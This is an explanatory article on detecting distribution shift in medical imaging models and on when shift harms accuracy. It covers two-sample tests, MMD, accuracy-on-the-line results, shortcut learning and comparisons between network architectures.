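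Lower scores on dataset classification may be more informative. Liu and He trained a network without labels on each of their six photograph collections and measured its loss on all six, where a lower loss is better. On LAION, a network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.801, almost as good as the 1.779 of one trained on LAION itself, while one trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.764. DataComp and LAION were also the pair that made dataset classification hardest. This loss measures how well a network matches different views of the same image, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy at naming objects or diseases.

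Developers don't have to keep datasets separate just because a network can tell them apart. Liu and He's network trained on a mixture of all six collections, with no more images in total, had the best average loss. Pooling is riskier when the dataset an image came from also predicts its label, as it did in the mammography study.

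## When does a shift detector raise an alarm, and does the alarm mean harm?

A hospital that uses a diagnostic model rarely has labels for its latest images, but it can still check whether they differ from the images used to validate the model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. An alarm means that the two batches of images differ by more than chance would easily explain, but the model may be just as accurate on the new batch.

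### Comparing two batches of images

A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 numbers, which is too many to compare reliably across a few hundred images. Most tests therefore reduce each image to a short list of features, which may come from an inner layer of a network or be the diagnostic model's outputs. The test then computes a single number for how far apart the two batches are, such as the distance between their average features.

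Any two batches differ a little. A permutation test mixes the batches together and divides them again at random to estimate how much difference chance alone produces. Suppose three old images have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and three new ones have 4, 5 and 6, so the new images are brighter by 3 on average. There are 20 ways to divide six images into an "old" and a "new" group of three, and only the actual division makes the new group brighter by 3. The p-value is the probability that the new images would be brighter by at least this much if both batches came from the same distribution. Here it is 1/20, or 0.05.

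Larger batches allow too many divisions to try them all. Badea and colleagues compared 200 X-rays with 200 others and reshuffled them 999 times. If b of the reshuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

They counted p < 0.05 as an alarm, which produces a false alarm in about one test in 20 when nothing has changed.

A comparison of averages misses some changes. If half the images become darker and half become brighter, the average brightness may stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem with a similarity score k, which is close to 1 for two images with similar features and close to 0 for two very different ones:

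MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 · average k between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across batches as within them, so the result is close to zero.

Another option is to test each feature separately. With 32 features, a common rule is to raise an alarm only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Without this Bonferroni correction, running 32 tests would cause frequent false alarms.

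### Training a classifier to separate the batches

Dataset classification can also serve as a two-sample test, with the old images as one dataset and the new images as the other. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that if both datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out images varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n.

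Suppose a classifier is right 53% of the time. With 1,000 held-out images, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so 53% is 1.9 standard deviations above chance and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. With 200 images, the standard deviation is 3.5 points and p is about 0.20. The same accuracy therefore raises an alarm only in the larger test.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 0.5 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximation

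power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the true accuracy is 53%, the test detects the difference 60% of the time with 1,000 held-out images and 21% of the time with 200. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 2,400 images. A small hospital that sees no alarm therefore has little evidence that nothing has changed.

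*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that the classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular similarity score. The classifier learns one yes-or-no feature, and the test compares its average between the old and new images. With batches of equal size, 53% accuracy means that the share of images the classifier labels "new" is 6 percentage points higher among the new images than among the old ones. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) warns that using accuracy may reduce the test's power somewhat, which matters most when samples are small.

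### Shifts that a detector misses

The images used to train the separating classifier can't also be used to test it. A simple classifier needs fewer training images, which leaves more for the test, but it may underfit and miss the shift.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) demonstrated this on photographs of the retina. The reference images ranged from adequate to excellent quality, while the new batch contained only adequate ones. A model that graded diabetic eye disease was right on 84% of the adequate images and 87% of all images, so the shift did some harm. Koch and colleagues trained three networks to tell the new batch from the reference images, using 1,000 training images from each. The table gives the share of tests that detected the shift.

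| Separating network | 100 test images | 200 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Network with four convolutional layers | 6% | 13% | 18% |

With 100 images, the smallest network raised an alarm barely more often than the 5% expected without a shift. A hospital using it would probably have concluded that image quality had not changed.

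A detector trained on too little data can also miss a shift. When the new batch contained only women, a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 images detected the shift in 4% of tests with 500 images, compared with 79% when it was trained on 30,000. Missing this shift would have mattered less, since the grading model was slightly more accurate on women than on patients overall.

Reducing images to features can also discard the difference before the test begins. When Koch and colleagues shrank the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels across, detection of the quality shift with 200 test images fell from 96% to 66%. Badea and colleagues reduced each X-ray to 64 principal components, the combinations of features that vary most between images. When they then moved the features only in directions outside those 64, the feature test raised no alarm in six attempts.

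Whether a test detects a shift also depends on the network that supplies the features. Roschewitz and colleagues lowered the share of women in a set of chest X-rays from 44% to 25%. Tests on features from the pneumonia model missed the change even with large batches, as did tests on features from a network trained to classify ImageNet images. Training a network for one task does little to preserve information that the task doesn't need. Tests on features from networks trained without labels did much better, detecting 85% of changes in the share of women on average with only 250 images.

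By contrast, tests on the model's outputs detected prevalence shifts best, and feature tests detected fewer than half of them. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore use both kinds of test in their procedure for identifying the type of shift.

### An early comparison of detectors

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected. These are some of their detection rates, averaged over all the simulated shifts:

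| What the test used | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the image classifier, tested separately | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels, tested separately | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Separating classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The image classifier's outputs, which a developer already has, were the best overall for detecting shift. But that result is an average over simulated shifts, so it depends on which shifts the researchers chose. Even with 10,000 images, a test on these outputs detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, though it always detected the strongest.

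Koch and colleagues instead ranked the separating classifier first. One likely reason is that their classifier had more training data. Rabanser and colleagues used half of the new images to train the separating classifier, so a batch of 100 left only 50 for training. Koch and colleagues trained theirs on hundreds or thousands of images separate from the test batch. The two studies also tested different shifts. Noise and rotation often disturb a classifier's outputs, whereas a change in the mix of male and female patients may barely affect them.

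Some shifts that raised alarms were harmless. In one test, the old images showed objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The detectors raised an alarm, but the image classifier remained as accurate as before. The detectors also flagged a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers generally treat as samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

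Rabanser and colleagues suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the images that the separating classifier most confidently predicts to be "new", then checking the model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. However, these are the most unusual images in the batch, and the model may do worse on them than on the rest, so the method is better suited to finding a problem than to measuring its size.

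### Changes that the output layer ignores

Badea and colleagues designed an experiment in which a shift was certain to be harmless. The experiment relies on a network's last layer, which computes each score as a weighted sum of features.

Take a network with two features, a and b, and one output:

score = 2a + b

An image with a = 1 and b = 4 has a score of 2 · 1 + 4 = 6. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b leaves the score at 2 · 2 + 2 = 6. If every image in a batch changed this way, the features would look quite different, but the model would give every patient the same score as before.

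A real network has many more such directions. The two chest X-ray networks in the study, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, each have 1,024 features and 18 outputs, of which 11 are active. The features can therefore move in 1,024 − 11 = 1,013 independent directions without changing any output. Badea and colleagues moved the features of NIH X-rays along one of these directions, at three strengths in each network. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases, and the output test in none.

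The output test could only have raised an alarm by chance, since the outputs hadn't changed. The feature test always raised one. It correctly detected that the features had changed, but a hospital that took the alarm as a sign of worse diagnoses would have been wrong every time. The shifts were fairly large, though no larger than those that ordinary image alterations can produce.

A more realistic experiment altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, with ten types of change at three strengths. The changes included brightness, blur, noise, rotation, lower resolution and a blocked centre. Across both networks, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Each test raised only one or two alarms in 30 comparisons of unaltered X-rays, so false alarms can't explain the difference. A lenient threshold can't explain it either, since the rates were still 90% and 42%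 when an alarm required p < 0.01.

For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that have no effect on the scores for the five findings under study. The share that did affect the scores, about 13%, is far more than the 0.5% expected for a change in a random direction.

### Which signals predicted harm

The feature test's higher alarm rate doesn't make it better or worse, because some of the alterations did little harm. Badea and colleagues therefore checked whether the size of each signal predicted the size of the harm. They fitted a simple relation between the two on nine types of alteration in one network, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth type in the other network. They compared this prediction with a baseline, the average harm from the nine types.

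They measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score and repeated the analysis with other measures. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's error, so a value below 1 means the signal predicted better than the baseline.

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| Change in average raw scores | 0.705 | 0.931 | 1.094 |
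| MMD on probabilities | 0.850 | 0.585 | 0.748 |
| MMD on features | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

For the Brier score, the three output-based signals beat the baseline by more than chance would explain, but the feature signal did not. For AUROC and F1, the order almost reversed, and the feature signal gave the best predictions. The best signal for a hospital therefore depends on which kind of harm it wants to catch.

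Part of the reason is that AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. When Badea and colleagues added a constant to all the scores for each finding, the Brier score worsened slightly and AUROC did not change. The Brier score is also calculated from the same probabilities as the best signal, which accounts for some of the agreement between them. Only the Brier comparison was planned in advance, so the reversal for AUROC and F1 is less certain.

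The two main networks had also scored below the study's minimum AUROC, and a weak model may respond to damaged images differently from a good one. Badea and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with their two networks trained on everyday photographs, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, which scored slightly above that minimum.

The feature test again raised an alarm in all six harmless controls, and the output test in none. Across the 60 cases with altered X-rays, the feature test raised 57 alarms and the output test 36. The change in average probabilities was again the best predictor of Brier harm, with an error 0.404 times the baseline's.

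This time, however, MMD on features also beat the baseline, with a ratio of 0.588. Features evidently contain some information about Brier harm in some networks, perhaps because stronger alterations tend to move the features further and do more damage. The harmless controls are firmer evidence, because they follow from how the output layer works. The ranking of signals may not hold in a hospital, since all 30 alterations were artificial and none reproduced a real change of scanner or patients.

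### Alarms at real hospitals

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a naturally occurring shift in 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one, using MMD on image features and the model's outputs together.

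The test raised an alarm only some time after the first wave of COVID-19 began. The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings it predicts, stayed about the same, so by that measure the shift was harmless.

That measure could have missed some kinds of harm. The labels came from the CheXpert labeller, whose 14 categories don't include COVID-19, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the model handled it. Averaging can also hide a loss on one finding. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but F1 for individual findings changed more.

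How much the patient mix had to change to raise an alarm depended on the patient group and the batch size. With 4,000 X-rays in each batch, replacing 5% of the new batch with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough. For patients over 65, it took 30%. For men, the detector raised an alarm at 40% with batches of 4,000, but raised none even at 50% with batches of 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and a harmful shift could have affected many patients by then.

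Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs 30 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring on census data and found that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect.

A larger shift isn't necessarily more harmful either. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) uses tissue patches from Camelyon17-WILDS. Its model, PathGen-CLIP, compares each patch with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The paper takes the three training hospitals as the reference and measures the shift at the other two.

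| | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Size of shift, compared with normal variation (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

Every detector easily detected both shifts, but the larger one by this measure did no harm. The test hospital was also where Koh and colleagues' networks had lost the most accuracy. The harm thus depends on the model as well as the images, so a detector that uses only the images can't predict it for every model.

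PathGen-CLIP's probabilities clustered around 0.5 at the hospital where AUROC fell. Guan and Zhou propose using such a loss of confidence as a warning sign. It worked here, but two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule, and a model can also be confidently wrong.

### Harm without an alarm

Badea and colleagues also found the reverse case. In the two additional networks, they made the smallest change to the features needed to raise all the scores by a chosen amount. The two larger increases worsened the Brier score in both networks and set off the output test each time. The feature test raised no alarm, because even a small change to the features can alter the scores if it is in a direction that affects them.

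This example was deliberately constructed, and clear examples from real hospital images are harder to find. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a simulated example with survey data instead of images. It weakened the link between two answers, whether a mental health condition interfered with a person's work and whether that person had sought treatment. The model's positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but tests that looked at one variable at a time did not reliably raise an alarm. Each answer can stay about as common as before even when the relation between the two changes.

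*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor meant to raise an alarm only when a model's errors increase. The paper proves that the monitor detects many harmful shifts, but also identifies a kind that it can miss. Making the monitor more sensitive helps catch these shifts but causes more false alarms.

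## Does a model that fits its training data poorly lose less under shift?

A model that fits its training data poorly often loses less accuracy under shift. On many shifts, this is only because it has little accuracy to lose, and a better-fitted model is more accurate on both the original and the shifted test sets. But on some shifts, a model that fits its training data less closely is more accurate on the shifted data.

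### One line for good and bad models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on in-distribution and shifted test sets. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar training images, to vision transformers. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually lay close to a single line. Stretching both axes with the probit transform made the line straighter.

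The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. One step up the scale is therefore worth 34 percentage points from 50% but only 14 from 84%, which reflects how much harder it is to gain a point near the top. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the probit, the line is

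Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + intercept

The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with computed fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
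| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also made models worse on purpose by training them on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They tested networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and varied settings such as model size and regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, each change moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99. They found the same on four other shifts, including fog and the satellite images.

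On these shifts, an undertrained network is no more robust than a fully trained but weaker one with the same in-distribution accuracy.

### Why a bad model has a small gap

If the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, every model loses the same amount on the probit scale, but not the same number of percentage points.

| In-distribution accuracy | Its probit | Probit after the shift | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy gap |
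|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.78 | 4% | 6 points |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40% | 20 points |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% | 8 points |

The worst model has the smallest gap, but it classifies only 4% of the shifted images correctly. If its accuracy on unshifted images improved from 10% to 60%, the gap would more than triple, but its accuracy on shifted images would rise tenfold, to about 40%.

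Measuring the loss in percentage points can also make an accurate model look more robust than it is. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet lost more percentage points than the much newer PNASNet, but less on the probit scale (0.31 compared with 0.36). PNASNet's smaller percentage-point loss is not evidence that its design makes it more robust to the shift, because a model that accurate would lose fewer percentage points than AlexNet even if both lost the same amount on the probit scale.

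Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to correct for this. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(slope · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + intercept)

All three models in the table have an effective robustness of zero. A model that scored 60% in distribution and 50% on the shifted images would have an effective robustness of 10 points. Some pretrained models do lie above the line like this.

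Even effective robustness can rise when a change makes a model worse. If the 95% model's task has ten classes and half of its answers are replaced with random guesses, it scores 52.5% in distribution and 48.7% on the shifted images. The line predicts only 33% on the shifted images for a model with 52.5% in distribution, so effective robustness has risen from zero to about 16 points, and the gap between the two scores has shrunk to about 4. Miller and colleagues describe this construction and point out that it lowers both accuracies. Effective robustness is therefore useful only alongside the two accuracies.

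The line in this example can't extend down to the accuracy of guessing. With ten classes, a model that guesses scores 10% on both test sets, while the line predicts 4% on the second. The first row of the table is therefore realistic only for a task with many classes, such as ImageNet's 1,000, where a model with 10% accuracy has learned something.

### Where the line comes from

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case with two equally common classes. An image is a list of numbers whose average is μ for one class and −μ for the other, with random variation of standard deviation σ around it. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and chooses a class by the sign of the total. The total is normally distributed within each class, so

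accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow. The probit of accuracy is therefore the classifier's ratio of signal to noise. Now let a shift multiply the difference between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also move the class averages by β in a random direction Δ. The new ratio gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + β · θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

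If an image consists of many numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero and the last term nearly disappears. Good and bad classifiers then lie on the same line, with slope α/γ.

This line passes through 50% on both axes, as it should when guessing scores 50%. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set α to 0.7 and γ to 1, so an accuracy of 60% falls to 57%, 80% to 72%, and 95% to 87.5%.

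The derivation covers only linear classifiers and very simple data, but it helps explain one of the exceptions. With ordinary Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. Such noise is equally strong in every direction, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. The noise therefore swamps small differences that were reliable in the training images, and the more a classifier depends on those differences, the more the noise hurts it. When the added noise varied in the same way as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

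In the simple model with this kind of noise, penalizing large weights makes a classifier more robust. Such a penalty usually makes a model fit its training data less closely, so a looser fit can help here.

### Camelyon17 has no such line

On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy at the test hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues had already seen wide variation between random seeds, but large differences between models remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs. Strongly altering the training images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

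One possible cause is that many patches come from the same few slides and look alike. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few originals. The results varied much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set. This fits Camelyon17, whose test hospital has only ten slides. If a network handles one slide's stain badly, it will probably misclassify many patches.

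*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also found no strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance under shifts that change how often each label occurs within each data source. The strength of the shift predicted performance much better. The study measured accuracy on the worst group and compared five runs that differed only in their random seed. Five runs are too few to rule out a linear relationship, especially if their in-distribution scores are close together.

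In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the test hospital can be inversely correlated on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of ten DenseNet-121 networks, which Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds, for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, more epochs raised accuracy slightly at the training hospitals and lowered it at the test hospital.

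The range of in-distribution accuracy was narrow, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed the layers in each group to use different features from one another. These layers covered a wider range and showed more clearly that accuracy at the test hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how they chose models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph, the falling trends merged into a vertical band. Studies that keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores miss the trends too. But the choice of models can't explain the lines on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, because Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch on those datasets.

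Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, combines birds with backgrounds and reverses the link between them in the test set so that models relying on shortcuts do poorly, and another contains text. These results show that inverse patterns occur, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often.

### How more training can add a shortcut

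The derivation of the line assumed that the shift was unrelated to the model's weights. The relation can reverse if the shift changes a cue that the model uses.

Suppose each tissue patch has three measurements, all with a standard deviation of 1. Cell shape averages +1 in tumour and −1 in normal tissue at every hospital. Colour averages +0.5 in tumour and −0.5 in normal tissue at the training hospital, but these averages are swapped at a new hospital. The third measurement is noise. The table shows a linear classifier at different stages of training.

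| Stage of training | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Weight on noise | Accuracy at training hospital | Accuracy at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 76% | 76% |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Late | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 87% | 75% |

Between the early and middle stages, the classifier learns to ignore noise, which helps at both hospitals. It then learns to use colour, which raises its score by 3 points at the training hospital and lowers it by 9 at the new one. Colour predicts the label in the training data, so the middle classifier underfits, and the late one is the best possible for that hospital. The late classifier would also score higher on held-out images from the training hospital, so the standard check for overfitting would not reveal the problem.

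Whether a poor fit helps therefore depends on what the model has failed to learn. The early classifier also underfits, but it has not yet learned something that is useful at both hospitals, so training it further would help at both.

In practice, models don't learn useful cues and shortcuts in such neat stages. They may learn a simple shortcut first, in which case stopping early would not help. A developer also can't find the best stopping point without labelled images from the new hospital, or from one that differs from the training data in a similar way.

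### Wrong labels and irrelevant details

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by training small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, changed some of the training labels at random, and trained the networks until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label.

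Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better on the shifted images when the label noise rate was 0% or 15%, but they did worse when it was 20% or 25%.

A second experiment used satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks and compared three situations:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy |
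|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
| Noise rate of 50% | Perfect | Negative |
| Noise rate of 50% | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with correct labels |

The networks with an imperfect fit were narrower, had stronger regularization or stopped training early. The training labels were equally noisy in the last two rows, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that how closely a model fits its training data can determine whether the line holds.

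Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with nuisance features, which are image details unrelated to the correct label. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on these details. Each gets only a small weight, which does little harm while the details vary as they did in training. If a shift moves many of them toward the wrong class, their small effects add up. More data doesn't necessarily help, because at the same noise rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In a simulation with a linear classifier, more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

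In these experiments, a shortcut without wrong labels did not reverse the relation. But Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding wrong labels, so wrong labels are probably one cause among several.

The public chest X-ray collections contain many wrong labels and hospital-specific cues, so they seem to meet two of the conditions. But researchers commonly stop training on them early, as Zech and colleagues did, which makes their networks less likely to memorize the wrong labels.

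### Subsets where better models do worse

Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy do better on a shifted test set as a whole, they can do worse on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to look for such images. They train hundreds or thousands of models, record which shifted images each one classifies correctly, and search for the subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy. They then check the result on models not used in the search.

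For chest X-rays, 1,800 models were trained on four collections to tell X-rays with a finding from those without one, then tested on MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

They also found large subsets of patches with a correlation of −0.3 or lower at two Camelyon17 hospitals (35,000 of 129,838 patches at one and 60,000 of 146,722 at the other). Unlike Miller and colleagues, they found a positive trend across all patches, but their threshold for a positive trend was a correlation of only 0.3, an R² of 0.09. Part of the disagreement may also come from testing on different hospitals, since the patch counts don't match either of the hospitals that Koh and colleagues held out.

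Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the reversal reflects shortcuts rather than the images being hard in general. The reversal also appeared, though less strongly, when they selected images using some families of networks and tested other families on them.

The evidence that the subsets exist is good, but the explanation for them is less certain. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Labeling errors are common in MIMIC-CXR, so they could account for part of the negative correlation. The images that almost every model gets wrong are a poor way to test this, because good and bad models score about the same on them.

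A correlation of −0.60 also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs, so better models could be consistently but only slightly worse on these images. And since the search picks images by their results, the subset can't be used to estimate how well models would do on a typical group of patients. It is more useful for finding possible problems, in this case with patients who have conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or a widened central chest.

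Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks with a clear line leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they should test. This is a fair criticism of a benchmark meant to detect shortcuts, but if the test images come from a real hospital, the line is still a useful fact about that hospital.

### A check on the chest X-ray networks

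In two of the shifts Rafferty and Rajan tested, the network with the lowest AUROC on its training dataset, out of seven, lost less than the network with the highest, though this may not mean that a poor fit helps. Of the networks trained on CheXpert, ConvNeXt-S had the lowest AUROC on CheXpert (0.742) and the highest on MIMIC-CXR (0.696), while DenseNet-161 had the highest on CheXpert (0.848) and the lowest on MIMIC-CXR (0.561). The difference was larger for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on ChestX-ray14. ConvNeXt-B, the weakest on MIMIC-CXR, fell from 0.760 to 0.741, while EfficientNetV2-S, the strongest, fell from 0.893 to 0.475.

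The results differ for other pairs of hospitals. The table shows the rank correlation between the seven networks' scores at their home hospital and at each other hospital, calculated from Rafferty and Rajan's AUROCs. A value of 1 means the networks rank in the same order at both hospitals, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
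| CheXpert | −0.93 | – | −0.61 | −0.21 |
| MIMIC-CXR | – | −0.54 | −0.96 | −0.18 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.59 | 0.41 | – | −0.09 |
| PadChest | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.13 | – |

Networks that scored higher at the hospital that supplied their training data tended to score lower at other hospitals if they were trained on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, but higher if they were trained on PadChest. Of the networks trained on PadChest, the two ConvNeXts had the lowest scores on PadChest itself and also scored lower than ResNet-50 at all three other hospitals. On CheXpert, for example, both scored 0.533 and ResNet-50 scored 0.642.

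With seven networks, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.79 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of the twelve correlations do, but they don't all have the same sign. Even these three are weaker evidence than the significance test implies, because the two ConvNeXts have similar designs and shouldn't count as independent.

It also isn't clear that the ConvNeXts underfitted. Overfitting can lower scores on held-out images too, so we would need their scores on the training images to tell which happened. All seven designs used the same learning rate and batch size, which may not have suited the ConvNeXts. But ConvNeXt-S trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.853 on held-out images from that dataset, close to most of the others, and still reached 0.708 on ChestX-ray14, where the five networks of other designs were near chance. Its design, rather than a poor fit, could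 therefore have helped it there.

Each network was trained with only one random seed, so these scores can't establish a difference between any two networks. A better test would be to train one design with several seeds on the same hospital's X-rays, save it after every epoch, and score each saved version at that hospital and the others. If, for most seeds, the scores at the other hospitals peaked well before the score at the training hospital, that would be good evidence that a looser fit helps.

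## Do architecture and pretraining change which shifts a model fails on?

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses, so the network relates distant parts of the image only gradually. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as a sequence. In every layer, a step called attention lets each patch use information from any other patch, however far away.

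Transformers and convolutional networks could well have different weaknesses, but public models rarely differ in design alone. Newer networks tend to be larger, and their developers train them on more images and alter those images more heavily. If a transformer trained on billions of web images recognizes more sketches than a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, any of these differences could be the reason.

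### Similar networks on generated weather and styles

Dünkel and colleagues made one of the fairer comparisons using CNS-Bench, the set of generated photographs with graded weather and style. They tested five networks of similar size, all trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In the table, corruption error counts all of a network's errors as a fraction of AlexNet's, and relative corruption error counts only the errors that the shift adds.

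| Network | Design | Accuracy, no shift | Accuracy, strongest shift | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 89% | 73% | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 93% | 79% | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 87% | 69% | 0.569 | 0.926 |
| DeiT3-B | Transformer | 91% | 79% | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| VMamba | State-space | 91% | 80% | 0.371 | 0.574 |

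VMamba belongs to a third family, which reads the patches in order and carries a running summary from one to the next.

ViT-B and DeiT3-B are almost the same transformer, but DeiT3-B uses a newer training recipe and has a relative corruption error 0.316 lower. DeiT3-B differs from ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, by only 0.076, so the training recipe mattered more here than the choice between attention and convolution.

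Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba is the most robust design and that modern transformers are more robust than modern convolutional networks, which is true on the relative measure. But ConvNeXt-B made the fewest errors overall, and the three best networks were within about a point of each other under the strongest shift. ConvNeXt-B lost more accuracy mainly because it started higher.

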